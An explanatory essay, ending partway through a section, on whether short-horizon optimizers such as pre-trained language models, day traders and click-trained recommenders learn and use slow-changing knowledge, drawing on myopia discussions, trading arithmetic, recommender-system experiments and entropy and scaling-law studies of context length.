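# When Short-Horizon Optimizers Start Using Long-Horizon Knowledge

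## What does it mean for a short-horizon optimizer to use long-horizon knowledge?

A short-horizon optimizer is a system whose training or pay depends only on results in the near future. Its reward horizon is the distance to those results, which is one day for some traders and one word for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But much of what determines near-term results changes slowly. A company's earning power changes little overnight, and the culprit in a murder mystery is the same person in chapter two as in chapter thirty. Such features are slow variables, and long-horizon knowledge is knowledge of them and of how they develop. Both AI research and finance raise the question of when a short-horizon optimizer starts to use this knowledge, and how capable it has to be first.

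Suppose a trader can buy shares today but must sell them tomorrow, so her pay depends on one day's price change. She can use fast cues, which are recent and easy to read, such as the last few trades or the market's direction since lunch. She can also study the business. If she notices that its main product has been losing customers for two years, she may conclude that tonight's results will disappoint and decide not to buy. She would then be using knowledge of a two-year trend to make a decision that is rewarded over one day.

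Suppose a language model is given a detective novel that stops just before it names the murderer. The last few words show that a name comes next, but which name depends on the plot.

This example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. In a 2019 lecture, before he used the mystery novel as an example, he said that a machine able to "perfectly predict the next word" would have "the equivalent of understanding", as Seabrook reported in *The Next Word* (2019). When Seabrook pressed him, he said more loosely that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. By October 2022 he was using the novel, which he described on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He said a really good system might narrow the name down to two or three choices,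 and that nobody could do that "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel". He told the story again to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the detective gathers everyone and begins to reveal the name, and Sutskever breaks off to say "Predict that word." He also made a bigger claim that day, quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) as well, that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

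The novel illustrates the idea well but is weak proof, because it shows what a good guess would require without having a model make one. A model could also get the name right through shortcuts. Its training data may have included the book or a review that gave away the ending, the genre favours culprits who seemed harmless, and the detective's behaviour just before the reveal may point to the colonel. Sutskever granted on Clearer Thinking that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", while anyone can measure how often a network guesses the next word. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), an essay that takes the opposite view, retells the story with Watson in it and asserts, also without offering a test, that language models can't do this.

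### How a language model earns its reward

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens as input and gives a probability for every possible next token. With "The cat sat on the mat", the model practices predicting "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat", and so on. Developers repeat this exercise tens of trillions of times, according to *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*.

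The score on each exercise is the loss, and lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose the novel has eight suspects. If the model gives each of them one chance in eight, the loss on the murderer's name is 3 bits. If it splits the probability evenly between the murderer and one other suspect, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives the murderer's name probability 1, the loss is zero. If it favors the wrong suspect so strongly that the true name gets only one chance in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens by making small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, according to Seabrook.

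The context is the earlier text that the model receives as input. Sutskever told Clearer Thinking that GPT-3 worked from about 2,000 words, and that the older recurrent networks had never worked successfully beyond about a hundred. Training sequences now often run to tens of thousands of tokens and sometimes to a million. A long context lets a model use distant evidence but doesn't guarantee that it will. Slow knowledge can also be stored in the model's parameters. In a detective novel, the information about who borrowed the key in chapter three has to come from the context, but knowledge of how arsenic works and how detective novels tend to end can come from the parameters.

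All of this describes pre-training, the first stage of training. A chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score whole answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This extends the reward horizon from one token to the length of the answer, which may be thousands of tokens. The model straight out of pre-training is therefore a clearer example of a short-horizon optimizer than the finished assistant.

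### What "myopic" runs together

AI safety researchers often call short-horizon systems myopic. The word covers at least three things, which need not match: how far ahead the reward lies, the timescale of the system's knowledge, and the timescale of its goals. For the trader who studies the company, the reward and the goal are both a day ahead, while the knowledge covers several years.

People are a familiar case of the mismatch. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a sum is thinking about the sum. The essay also draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by continually predicting its next sensation. Someone facing a tiger has to make a very short-term prediction, but the best preparation is general knowledge of tigers, such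 as that they pounce, which was just as true last year.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, divides the ground differently, and its terms are useful.

A system has cognitive myopia if it doesn't consider the future at all. Pre-training gives a model no reason to become myopic in this sense. For example, when predicting the next move in a recorded chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply several moves later, because the player who chose the move was doing the same.

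Value myopia means placing no value on anything after the present step. For a predictor, only the accuracy of the very next prediction would count. The post argues that language models also fall short of this because of their design. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which the computation at each token produces intermediate results that the computations at later tokens can read. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation partly to reduce errors on later tokens. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is" and the location doesn't help predict it.

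Consequence-blindness is choosing an output without regard to its effects. A pre-trained model has no incentive to steer a text towards something easier to predict, because its predictions can't change the training text. A trader whose orders are too small to move the price is in much the same position.

A commenter on the post built a small model that separates the last two ideas, which are easy to confuse. Let *x* be a passage, *z*₁ the next item and *z*₂ the item after that. A shared component *f* turns the passage into a summary, *y* = *f*(*x*). One component, *g*₁, predicts *z*₁ from *y*. Another, *g*₂, predicts *z*₂ from *y* and the true *z*₁. Errors on *z*₁ adjust *f* and *g*₁, and errors on *z*₂ adjust *f* and *g*₂. Training therefore adjusts *g*₁ only to predict *z*₁, but it adjusts *f* to help predict both items. If *f* is small, it will lose some accuracy on *z*₁ where that improves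 accuracy on *z*₂ by more. (Other commenters noted that this tradeoff disappears with unlimited capacity.) Suppose that *z*₂ is always 0 after *z*₁ = 0, and depends on *x* in some complicated way after *z*₁ = 1. Predicting *z*₁ = 0 more often would not improve accuracy on *z*₂, because *g*₂ receives the true *z*₁ from the data whatever *g*₁ predicted. The system as a whole therefore learns to prepare for later items, but not to influence them.

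This complicates the idea of a one-token reward horizon, because each prediction is scored on one token, but training also credits the computation behind it for whatever it contributes later in the same text. Consequence-blindness weakens when the training text includes the output of language models. A later comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds that consequence-blindness fails for OpenAI's o1, which learned by reinforcement on its own written reasoning, so each token it produced became input for the next steps.

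Of the post's three terms, only cognitive myopia is about knowledge. A system can be short-sighted in both other respects and still draw on facts that span decades. Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, written with a co-author, describes a "time-limited myopic" agent, which gives no weight to the future and so would never imitate a person badly now in order to make later imitation easier. That restricts what the agent wants. It leaves open how much the agent understands about the person it imitates. (Whether short-horizon training can also produce long-term goals is a different question.)

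### Why short-horizon data can teach slow facts

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that a system trained on many short-horizon data points can still learn a lot about how the world works over longer timescales. He was responding to a critic who suggested that current methods are almost in contradiction with long-term goals, because they need enormous numbers of examples that developers can score quickly. Christiano agreed with part of this, but he pointed out that existing language models learn from next-token prediction and can still judge reasonably well what long-run effects different actions would have.

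A language model trained to predict the next token can learn about long-term processes because writing compresses time. A history of a war puts the causes and the peace treaty a few pages apart, and a magazine profile covers ten years of a company in 3,000 words. The outcome appears a few hundred tokens later and counts towards the loss like any other token. Daily share prices don't compress time in this way. Ten years of them is about 2,500 numbers, and the effects of a slow change in the business are spread across them and obscured by a lot of noise. A trading system that learns from prices alone should therefore have more difficulty learning about slow changes than a language model does.

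Christiano's reservation is that he expects AI systems to be worse at complex skills that can be judged only over long periods, such as running a company well for a decade, because training on them offers few scored attempts and costs more. He also reported others' reply that nearly every long task gives plenty of early feedback to someone who knows what to look for. His own view was that most planning consists of short-horizon thinking about long-horizon questions, in which one reasons a step at a time, drafts a plan, and revises it. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* similarly predicts that developers will train good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer it to tasks with slow feedback.

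More important here is a question Christiano considered legitimate and left open, whether forming new concepts or coming to understand an area deeply is itself longer-horizon work. If it is, next-token training might yield many facts about slow processes without a good account of how those facts are related. But if deep understanding is made of small steps that each lower the loss a little, the same training should eventually produce it. His argument doesn't settle which of these happens, and to ask that we have to define "use".

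### Three grades of use

"Using slow knowledge" can mean something quite modest or something very demanding. Three grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Statistical benefit: the system predicts better with distant evidence than without it.
2. Tracking: some quantity inside the system follows a slow variable over many steps, and the predictions draw on it.
3. A deep model: the system represents the process that generates the data, well enough that its predictions hold up when fast cues mislead.

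Statistical benefit is the easiest to measure. Let L(recent) be the model's average loss when it is given only the last few hundred words, and L(all) its average loss when it is given all the preceding text. If L(recent) − L(all) is above zero, distant text improves prediction. But the improvement may come from repeated words alone. An unusual surname in chapter one makes the same surname more likely in chapter thirty, and a model can use that to lower its loss without representing the events of the story.

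*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, a talk between Sutskever and Huang, describes an early example of tracking. Before the first GPT, OpenAI researchers trained a small recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Once the network predicted well enough, one of its artificial neurons corresponded to the sentiment of the review, that is, whether the writer was pleased. The reward horizon was a single character, although a reviewer's opinion usually lasts for hundreds. Training used only next-character errors, so the neuron presumably survived because it reduced them. Tracking a reviewer's sentiment is still far from understanding the reasons for it.

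We can tell whether a system has a deep model when the two kinds of evidence disagree. Suppose the last fifty pages of the novel make the gardener look guilty, but a train timetable in chapter four rules him out. A system that only tracks how suspicious each character looks will name the gardener. To name someone else for the right reason, a system has to represent who could have been where. The trader faces a similar conflict on the evening before a company publishes its accounts, when its shares have climbed all week on rumour while it runs out of cash.

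Ordinary output may not reveal how far an optimizer is using long-horizon knowledge. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* illustrates this with a spy who drives through a foreign city and wants to pass for a local. He begins by copying common manoeuvres and avoiding U-turns. Then he learns to keep out of dead ends, and eventually he picks a destination and plans a route on a map, as real drivers do. At every stage, an onlooker sees a car making one turn at a time. The crude method and the map produce the same turn on most streets, but they would produce different turns if a road were closed.

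Sutskever has since become more cautious about how well the learning generalizes. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a late-2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so the remark is dated as a measurement. It still raises the right worry about deep models, because a shortcut and a real grasp of the process can produce similar scores on familiar text but different scores on unfamiliar text.

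A system is graded separately on each slow variable. One language model might have a deep model of arithmetic, track the mood of a review, and get only a statistical benefit from the plot of a novel, so there may be many transitions at different levels of capability. The two fields also lack a common unit of capability. For language models, the usual measures are training data, parameter count and training compute. For traders and trading firms, the nearest equivalent is processing power, which is how much information they can collect and analyse before they have to act.

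## When is slow knowledge worth its cost for a short-term reward?

Collecting and analysing information costs money or computation, so even a very capable short-horizon optimizer has reason to ignore some facts that would help it. Using a slow variable pays when:

improvement in the next step, given the fast cues already in use > cost of learning, storing and computing the variable

For a language model, the left side is how much its average loss falls when it has the slow variable as well as the fast cues. For a trader, it is the extra return per day. The right side includes the data and effort needed to learn the variable, the parameters or memory that could hold something else, and the time spent computing at every prediction. The optimizer learns the variable once but benefits at every later step, so some things are worth learning for an optimizer that makes a trillion predictions but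 not for one that makes a thousand.

Training approximates this calculation without anyone doing it explicitly, because a model of limited size that uses parameters to store a rarely useful fact loses accuracy elsewhere.

### Screening off

The phrase "given the fast cues already in use" matters because a fast cue can make a slow variable redundant. A fast cue screens off a slow variable if, once the optimizer has the cue, the slow variable doesn't improve its prediction of the next step, so P(next | fast, slow) = P(next | fast). For example, once the detective has named the colonel and the constable steps forward to arrest him, a reader who has seen only the last few sentences can predict whose name comes next as well as one who followed every clue through the first 300 pages.

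An asset's price can already reflect its fundamentals, the facts that determine its long-run value, chiefly future earnings and dividends. Suppose a company's prospects justify a share price of $50 and the shares already trade at $50. Its prospects explain why the price is $50 and not $5, but they don't help anyone guess whether it will rise tomorrow. If the shares trade at $45, the price doesn't fully reflect those prospects, and a trader who knows the fundamentals has an advantage. How much the trader can expect to make from it in a day depends on how quickly the gap closes.

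This makes it harder to judge capability from behaviour. A trader who ignores fundamentals may be unable to analyse them, or she may have worked out that the price already reflects them. Her trades could look the same in both cases.

### A share that is 10% too cheap

A share's mispricing is the percentage gap between its price and its fundamental value. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 10%, so a gap of that size is ordinary, and a half-life of 252 trading days, so half of any gap closes in a year. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic.

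The fraction of the gap that closes in one day is 1 − 2^(−1/252), or about 0.275%. A stock that is 10% too cheap should rise by 10% × 0.00275 = 0.0275% tomorrow because of its mispricing. Everything else that moves the price, such as news and other people's orders, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2% a day. R-squared, the proportion of the variation in daily returns that mispricing explains, is (0.0275 / 2)², or about 0.0002.

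The trader has to find the pattern in past data before she can rely on it. The usual test is the t-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error, and researchers commonly ask for a value of at least 2. With *N* daily observations, the t-statistic is about √*N* × 0.0275 / 2. Reaching 2 therefore takes about 21,000 observations, which is 84 years of data on one share or one year on 84 independent shares. Real shares tend to move together, so she would need more than 84. This assumes she can measure mispricing exactly.

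Suppose that buying a share and selling it again costs 0.05%. The one-day trade has an expected gain of 0.0275% before costs, so she loses 0.0225% on average even though she is right about the company. To break even in a day, she needs a gap of about 18%. If mispricing follows a bell curve, gaps that large in either direction occur about 7% of the time.

There is an exception when a trader has already decided, based on a fast cue, to buy one of two shares. She will pay the trading cost whichever she picks, so choosing the cheaper one gains her a little at no extra trading cost. She may therefore use slow knowledge to break ties long before it would earn enough to justify a trade on its own.

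The half-life makes a large difference:

| Half-life of the gap | Expected one-day gain on a 10% gap | Gain after a 0.05% cost | Stock-days needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0.109% | +0.059% | 1,300 |
| 126 days | 0.055% | +0.005% | 5,300 |
| 252 days | 0.0275% | −0.0225% | 21,000 |
| 1,260 days (five years) | 0.0055% | −0.0445% | 530,000 |

The one-day trade breaks even at a half-life of about 138 days. Doubling the half-life halves the daily gain and quadruples the data needed to detect it. With a half-life of five years, a trader who watched a single share would need about 2,100 years of data.

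Watching 1,000 independent shares would help her learn, because she could collect 21,000 stock-days of data in a month, but each one-day trade on a 10% gap would still lose money. If the trading cost fell to 0.01%, she would make 0.0175% a day after that cost. On $10 million that comes to about $441,000 a year, too little to pay for a research team that costs $1 million. On $100 million she would make $4.4 million with the same knowledge. Two firms with equally good analysts could therefore make opposite decisions about using their analysts' knowledge, because they manage different amounts of money.

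Most of the difficulty comes from the short reward horizon. Over a year, half the gap closes, which is worth 5% against noise of about 30%. R-squared rises to about 0.025, more than a hundred times the one-day value, and the trader would pay the trading cost only once.

A second reason to study fundamentals, which the example leaves out, is that other traders may act on them before tomorrow's close. Using distant text poses a similar problem for a language model, because the signal is faint and there is a lot of noise.

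### Recommenders and the next click

Recommender systems provide real measurements of the benefit of slow knowledge. These programs choose which advertisement or video to show someone, and developers often train them to predict whether the person will click on it, so the reward horizon is a single click. The person's last few clicks are fast cues, and their lasting tastes are a slow variable. Companies test new versions against old ones on live users, so they have good figures for the benefit.

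*Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes SIM, which chooses advertisements for the Chinese retailer Alibaba. SIM drew on up to 54,000 actions from 180 days of each user's behaviour, while its predecessor could handle only 1,000. In a month-long test, the click rate rose by 7.1% and revenue per thousand advertisements shown rose by 4.4%.

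They also compared SIM's clicks with those of an older model that saw only the last 14 days. The two were nearly the same for product categories the user had looked at within those 14 days, but SIM got a larger share of its clicks from categories the user had last looked at before then. We would expect this from screening off, because recent clicks already show recent interests, and old records add information only about interests that recent clicks don't show.

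Having the records wasn't enough, though. On a public set of Amazon book reviews, Qi and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that used only the latest 10 reviews scored 0.7276. Adding the average of up to 90 older reviews raised this to just 0.7280. When the model instead searched for the older reviews relevant to the book in question, it scored 0.7510. The same old data was close to worthless to one model and valuable to another. (On a larger set of shopping records, averaging helped more, but searching still did best.)

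The search Alibaba deployed is simple. To score an advertisement for a camera, it fetches the user's past behaviour in the camera category and passes it to a second stage, which weighs each action. A more complex search did slightly better on Alibaba's own data, with an AUC of 0.6625 against 0.6604. The engineers chose the simpler one because it needed less computation and storage, and the system has about 30 milliseconds to respond.

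Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app whose average user had watched 14,500 videos in six months, later made a better search practical. *TWIN* (Chang, Zang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a category search picked 100 of a user's past videos, only 40 were among the 100 that the second stage would have rated most relevant. The new method found 94 of those 100. It raised watch time by 3.7% to 6.2% over the category search and by 1.4% to 2.8% over the subtler kind of search. The rival methods also searched long histories, so these gains come from using old data better and are little evidence of the value of having more of it.

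Capability also matters more directly, because a bigger network can make a longer history worth reading when a smaller one would get little from it. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, built a recommender that reads up to 10,000 actions without a separate search. *LONGER* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recommender's accuracy rose with the length of the history along a power law, and that networks with more layers gained more from long histories, up to a point. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025), also about Douyin, found that quality rose smoothly with both the length of the history and the capacity of the part of the model that reads it.

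Recent actions still account for much of the gain. Chai and colleagues had the model read the whole history once but do the heavier processing only for the latest 40% of it. This kept about 96% of the gain with 54% of the computation.

At Meta, the threshold moved because costs fell. The company used to copy a user's history into every training example, so it stored the same records many times. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* that when histories reached about 4,000 actions, the systems handling this data used three quarters as much power as the training. Meta's engineers then stored each history once and looked it up when needed.

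On one platform, prediction error fell by a further 1.2% as histories grew from 4,000 to 64,000 actions. The company counts a 1% improvement as a success. For the live tests, the engineers weighed accuracy against the computing required and stopped at 16,000 actions on that platform and 10,000 on another. The main measures of engagement rose by 0.22% and 0.14%. Old clicks now took less computing to use, though their value hadn't changed. The same storage scheme supports HSTU, a Meta design that reads the entire sequence of actions. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes tests of HSTU's successor on histories of 3,072 to 16,384 actions. That model saved more computing by training on samples of around 4,400 actions and reading the full 16,384 only in use.

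Knowledge that changes slowly can take less computation to use. In *SequenceO1*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended Douyin's user histories to 100,000 actions, about a year of use, and compressed them into a summary of roughly 1,000 entries. A person's long-term tastes hardly change between one video and the next, so the system can reuse the summary for up to an hour. Processing the full history for each request would take about 64 times as much computation, and the summary kept 83% of the accuracy gain. A user's long-term tastes may contribute little to each click, just as a share's slow mispricing contributed little to each day's return, but the recommender doesn't have to work them out again every time.

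In a one-month test, users finished 2.3% more videos and spent 1.5% more time on Douyin than under the previous system. That system read the latest 10,000 actions directly and searched a compressed version of the older ones. Kuaishou's *ECHO* (2026), also built for histories of 100,000 actions, raised time spent by 0.24% on one app and 0.37% on another. Both companies already had systems that made good use of long histories, so it is unsurprising that they gained less than Alibaba.

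Of the three grades of use, these results establish statistical benefit. A summary of someone's tastes might count as tracking, but none of the results requires a deep model of why those tastes changed, and SIM's category search clearly doesn't contain one. Engineers also decided how much history each system would receive, partly based on tests that lasted weeks. The threshold therefore depended on a company's budget and how long it was willing to wait for results, as well as on what a network trained on single clicks could do.

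### Where more skill stops helping

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that information-processing skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. At first, predicting further ahead takes more skill and data. But many real systems are chaotic, meaning roughly that small differences in their present state grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Beyond some horizon, a forecaster of modest ability can make the best available prediction, which is a simple baseline such as the historical average. Elaborate weather models, for instance, beat simple ones over days but lose their advantage further out. Skill therefore helps most at intermediate horizons, on questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

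Their main concern is whether AI would run companies and countries better than people do. They count choosing shares to maximize next week's return as a short-term goal, which AI could pursue well.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the argument misapplies chaos theory. The standard result concerns systems confined to a bounded range of states, many of which settle into a fixed long-run pattern that retains no trace of the starting point. An economy isn't confined this way, because there is no relevant cap on the resources people can acquire or the technologies they can develop. Growth and technical progress have continued over long periods without settling into noise. One of the essay's authors answered that such trends are predictable, but a relatively simple baseline captures them best, since complicated rules are more sensitive to noise.

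A short-horizon optimizer often needs only the present value of a slow variable. Knowing that it is January helps a forecaster predict tomorrow's temperature, even though chaos makes it impossible to predict whether it will rain on a given day in March.

Estimation error matters more when the slow variable is itself a forecast, as fundamentals are. A share's value depends on earnings many years away. Suppose the trader's estimate of mispricing contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 10%, equal to that of the mispricing itself. R-squared halves, and she needs about 42,000 stock-days of data instead of 21,000. A more capable trader can reduce error that comes from poor analysis, but not error that comes from chaos in the company's future.

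Kosoy's point suggests that skill at predicting some slow variables will keep earning reward. A mispricing fades, with only a thirty-second of the original gap left after five years, but a company that finds a cheaper way to make batteries keeps that advantage and can build its next improvement on it. A trader who understood the technology might foresee consequences that a simple trend line would miss, but she would profit only from those not already in the price. If the baseline captures nearly everything predictable, as the essay's author replied, then optimizers should pick up long-run trends at a modest level of capability and gain little from them afterwards.

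I think the evidence favours a middle position, close to that of AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence but doesn't show that the advantage is close to zero. Finding a good simple rule can itself be hard. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, asks whether people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world. In online shopping they evidently hadn't, since Alibaba's model before SIM could handle only 1,000 actions from users who had taken tens of thousands.

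## How far back does text help, and how does that distance grow with training?

Engineers at Alibaba and Douyin decided how many months of clicks their recommenders would use. A language model can use all the text that fits in its context, so researchers can measure how much each additional stretch of text improves its next guess. Long before today's models existed, researchers studied the same question by having people guess.

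### Conditional entropy and code length

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a reader who knows a given amount of the preceding text. Suppose the next word of a novel is the murderer's name, and a reader who knows only the last chapter is left with four suspects, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The names carry −log₂ *p* bits each, or 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their weighted average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If a reader who also knows the fifty pages before that chapter can rule out the last two names, and the odds between the other two are still two to one, the uncertainty drops to 0.92 bits. Earlier pages can raise the uncertainty in a particular case, but averaged over many texts, more context never does.

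Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so researchers use a model's instead. A token's code length is the model's loss on that token. The name comes from data compression, where a program using the model's predictions needs about that many bits to store the token. If a model gives each of the four suspects a probability of 1/4, the code length is 2 bits whichever name follows, although the conditional entropy is only 1.75 bits. On average, code length can't be lower than conditional entropy, and the excess reflects what the model hasn't learned.

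If code length falls as the context grows, the distant text contains something useful and the model is using it. If code length levels off, the text may contain nothing more that is useful, or the model may be unable to use what is there.

### From a hundred characters to ten thousand

Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text after reading passages of different lengths. With 26 letters and a space, a reader who knew nothing about English would face 4.8 bits of uncertainty per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shannon's estimate for English was about 1 bit. He thought the uncertainty stopped falling after around 100 characters of preceding text. If so, a next-character predictor would gain almost nothing from text more than a sentence or two back, and knowing a novel's plot would hardly increase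 its reward.

In 1990, Hilberg argued that the same data fit a curve that keeps falling as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of characters the reader has seen. If the uncertainty is 1 bit at 100 characters, Shannon's plateau keeps it at 1 bit at 10,000, while Hilberg's curve takes it down to 0.1 bits. Hilberg could not test which was right because his sequences ended at 100 characters, as Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) point out in *L²M*.

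Language models made it possible to measure longer distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) played Shannon's game with four of them. They trained one themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and less than a hundredth of the usual data. The other three were public: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen3, with 8 billion. On C4, a large collection of web pages, code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no plateau in any model. Three of the four agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, although they differed at distances under 100.

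Shannon's plateau therefore came too early. Hilberg's curve also fits poorly, because the decline is much slower than extrapolating from short passages would suggest. Beyond the first thousand characters, more text reliably helps, but only a little.

The C4 measurement has a possible flaw. Each sample began within the first hundred characters of its document, so tokens with more context also came later in the document, and later text might be easier to predict. For Wikipedia, though, Scheibner and colleagues cut long articles into several samples, and code length still kept falling. They also included dated BBC articles so they could test models on text published after training.

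Poetry behaved differently. Its code lengths were considerably longer than those of web pages or Wikipedia, and they seemed to reach a real plateau. A poem may contain less that helps with its own later lines, or the models may have seen too little poetry to find it, and Scheibner and colleagues leave both explanations open. (The poetry test also covered only half as many tokens.)

As the context grew to include more distant text, the model became almost certain about a rising share of tokens. The other tokens also became slightly easier to predict, and the two changes contributed about equally to the decline in average uncertainty.

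Scheibner and colleagues had trained one model themselves, so they could measure the curve at intervals during training. The model soon came close to its final code length at short distances but improved much more slowly at long ones, so it gradually learned to use text from further back. The effect was small but clear. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found the same order over contexts of 1,024 tokens, with models learning short-range information first and longer-range correlations later.

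### Why more data should lengthen the usable context

One explanation for this order is that relationships between distant words are weak, and a learner needs more examples to distinguish a weak relationship from chance. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a formula for the usable context length, n*, which is how far back a trained model can usefully draw on text. They call it the prediction time horizon. The derivation has four steps.

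Suppose "wolf" and "forest" each make up one token in a thousand. By chance alone, "forest" would appear exactly 20 tokens after "wolf" about once per million tokens. If it actually does so three times per million, the difference, two per million, is the pair's covariance at a distance of 20. Cagnetta and colleagues computed this covariance for every pair of tokens and measured the strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value). This signal weakens with distance *n* roughly as n^(−β), so a larger β means it fades faster.

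In a training set of a million tokens, "wolf" and "forest" would appear at that distance about three times when chance predicts one, a difference luck could easily produce. In 100 million tokens, they would appear about 300 times when chance predicts 100, which would almost never happen by luck. In general, the noise, or random error, in an estimated frequency shrinks as P^(−1/2), where *P* is the number of training tokens, so halving the noise takes four times as much data.

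**The threshold.** A model can begin to use text at distance *n* when the signal there stands out from the noise. Setting the two equal, n^(−β) = P^(−1/2), and solving for *n* gives

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

**The loss.** Let H(n) be the conditional entropy given *n* earlier tokens. In the theory it approaches its final value H(∞) as n^(−γ), where a larger γ means that extra context pays off sooner. If a model uses everything within n* well and nothing beyond it, its loss exceeds H(∞) by about (n*)^(−γ). Substituting the formula for n* gives

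loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the text within n*, so most of the remaining loss comes from the limit on distance. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss approached its final value faster than the formula's overall rate. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks.

They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens, but had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length to count. Several kinds of model gave consistent values of γ, including two that weren't transformers, which suggests that γ depends more on the text than on the network.

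| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (how fast uncertainty falls with context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (how fast correlations fade with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Data needed to double n* | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Data needed for a tenfold n* | 58 times | 76 times |

The predicted exponents matched the rate at which loss fell with more data in models trained from scratch. This match is impressive because the exponents were not fitted to those loss curves.

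A stricter test compared the loss curves for different context lengths. As training data grows, the loss with 10 tokens of context follows a different curve from the loss with 20, but according to the theory the two curves differ only in scale. On TinyStories, the 20-token curve should match the 10-token curve with the data multiplied by 3.4 and the loss lowered by 20%. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled all their curves in this way, the curves overlapped almost exactly. WikiText gave the same result. This supports the mechanism as well as the final exponent, because longer contexts would be unlikely to become useful at the predicted amounts of data for some other reason.

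The returns diminish quickly. With β at 0.88, ten times the data makes the usable context, n*, 3.7 times as long. Doubling n* takes 3.4 times the data and removes only about a fifth of the loss that more context could still remove. Extending n* from 30 tokens to 300 would take 58 times the data, if the rule still held at that distance.

However, the test reached only a few tens of tokens. At nearly five characters per token, 30 tokens come to about 140 characters, which is close to where Shannon thought the uncertainty stopped falling. The theory has therefore passed its test over a few sentences, while the gains that Scheibner and colleagues measured extend across thousands of characters. In WikiText, the correlations change their rate of decay at around 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues estimated β from the range before that change. In C4, Scheibner and colleagues found that correlations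 between individual characters drop steeply at first, then fade very slowly over thousands of characters. A single β is unlikely to describe both ranges, which matters for anyone using the rule to forecast.

Counting pairs of tokens may also be the wrong way to measure long-range dependence. If a text repeats one randomly chosen token forever, every pair of tokens is perfectly correlated at any distance, yet a reader who has seen the last token gains nothing from the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that pairwise correlations can suggest long-range dependence where there is none. They also built two artificial sources whose pairwise correlations fade in the same way, although distant parts share much more information in one than in the other. Pairwise correlations probably miss some of the long-range dependence in a detective novel, where a train timetable may clear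 the gardener only in combination with a remark about a stopped clock.

Chen and colleagues prefer to measure how much information the first half of a passage gives about the second half as a whole. Using a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, they found that this information grows as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens, both in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia. Distant parts of a text therefore do depend on each other, even if pairwise counts are a poor guide to how much data a model needs before it can use that dependence. Cagnetta and colleagues themselves mention an artificial language that one type of network learned from less data than the pairwise threshold requires.

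### Longer contexts and larger models

Capability depends on more than data, but the theory is designed to describe networks large enough for data to be the only constraint, so it can't show how n* depends on model size.

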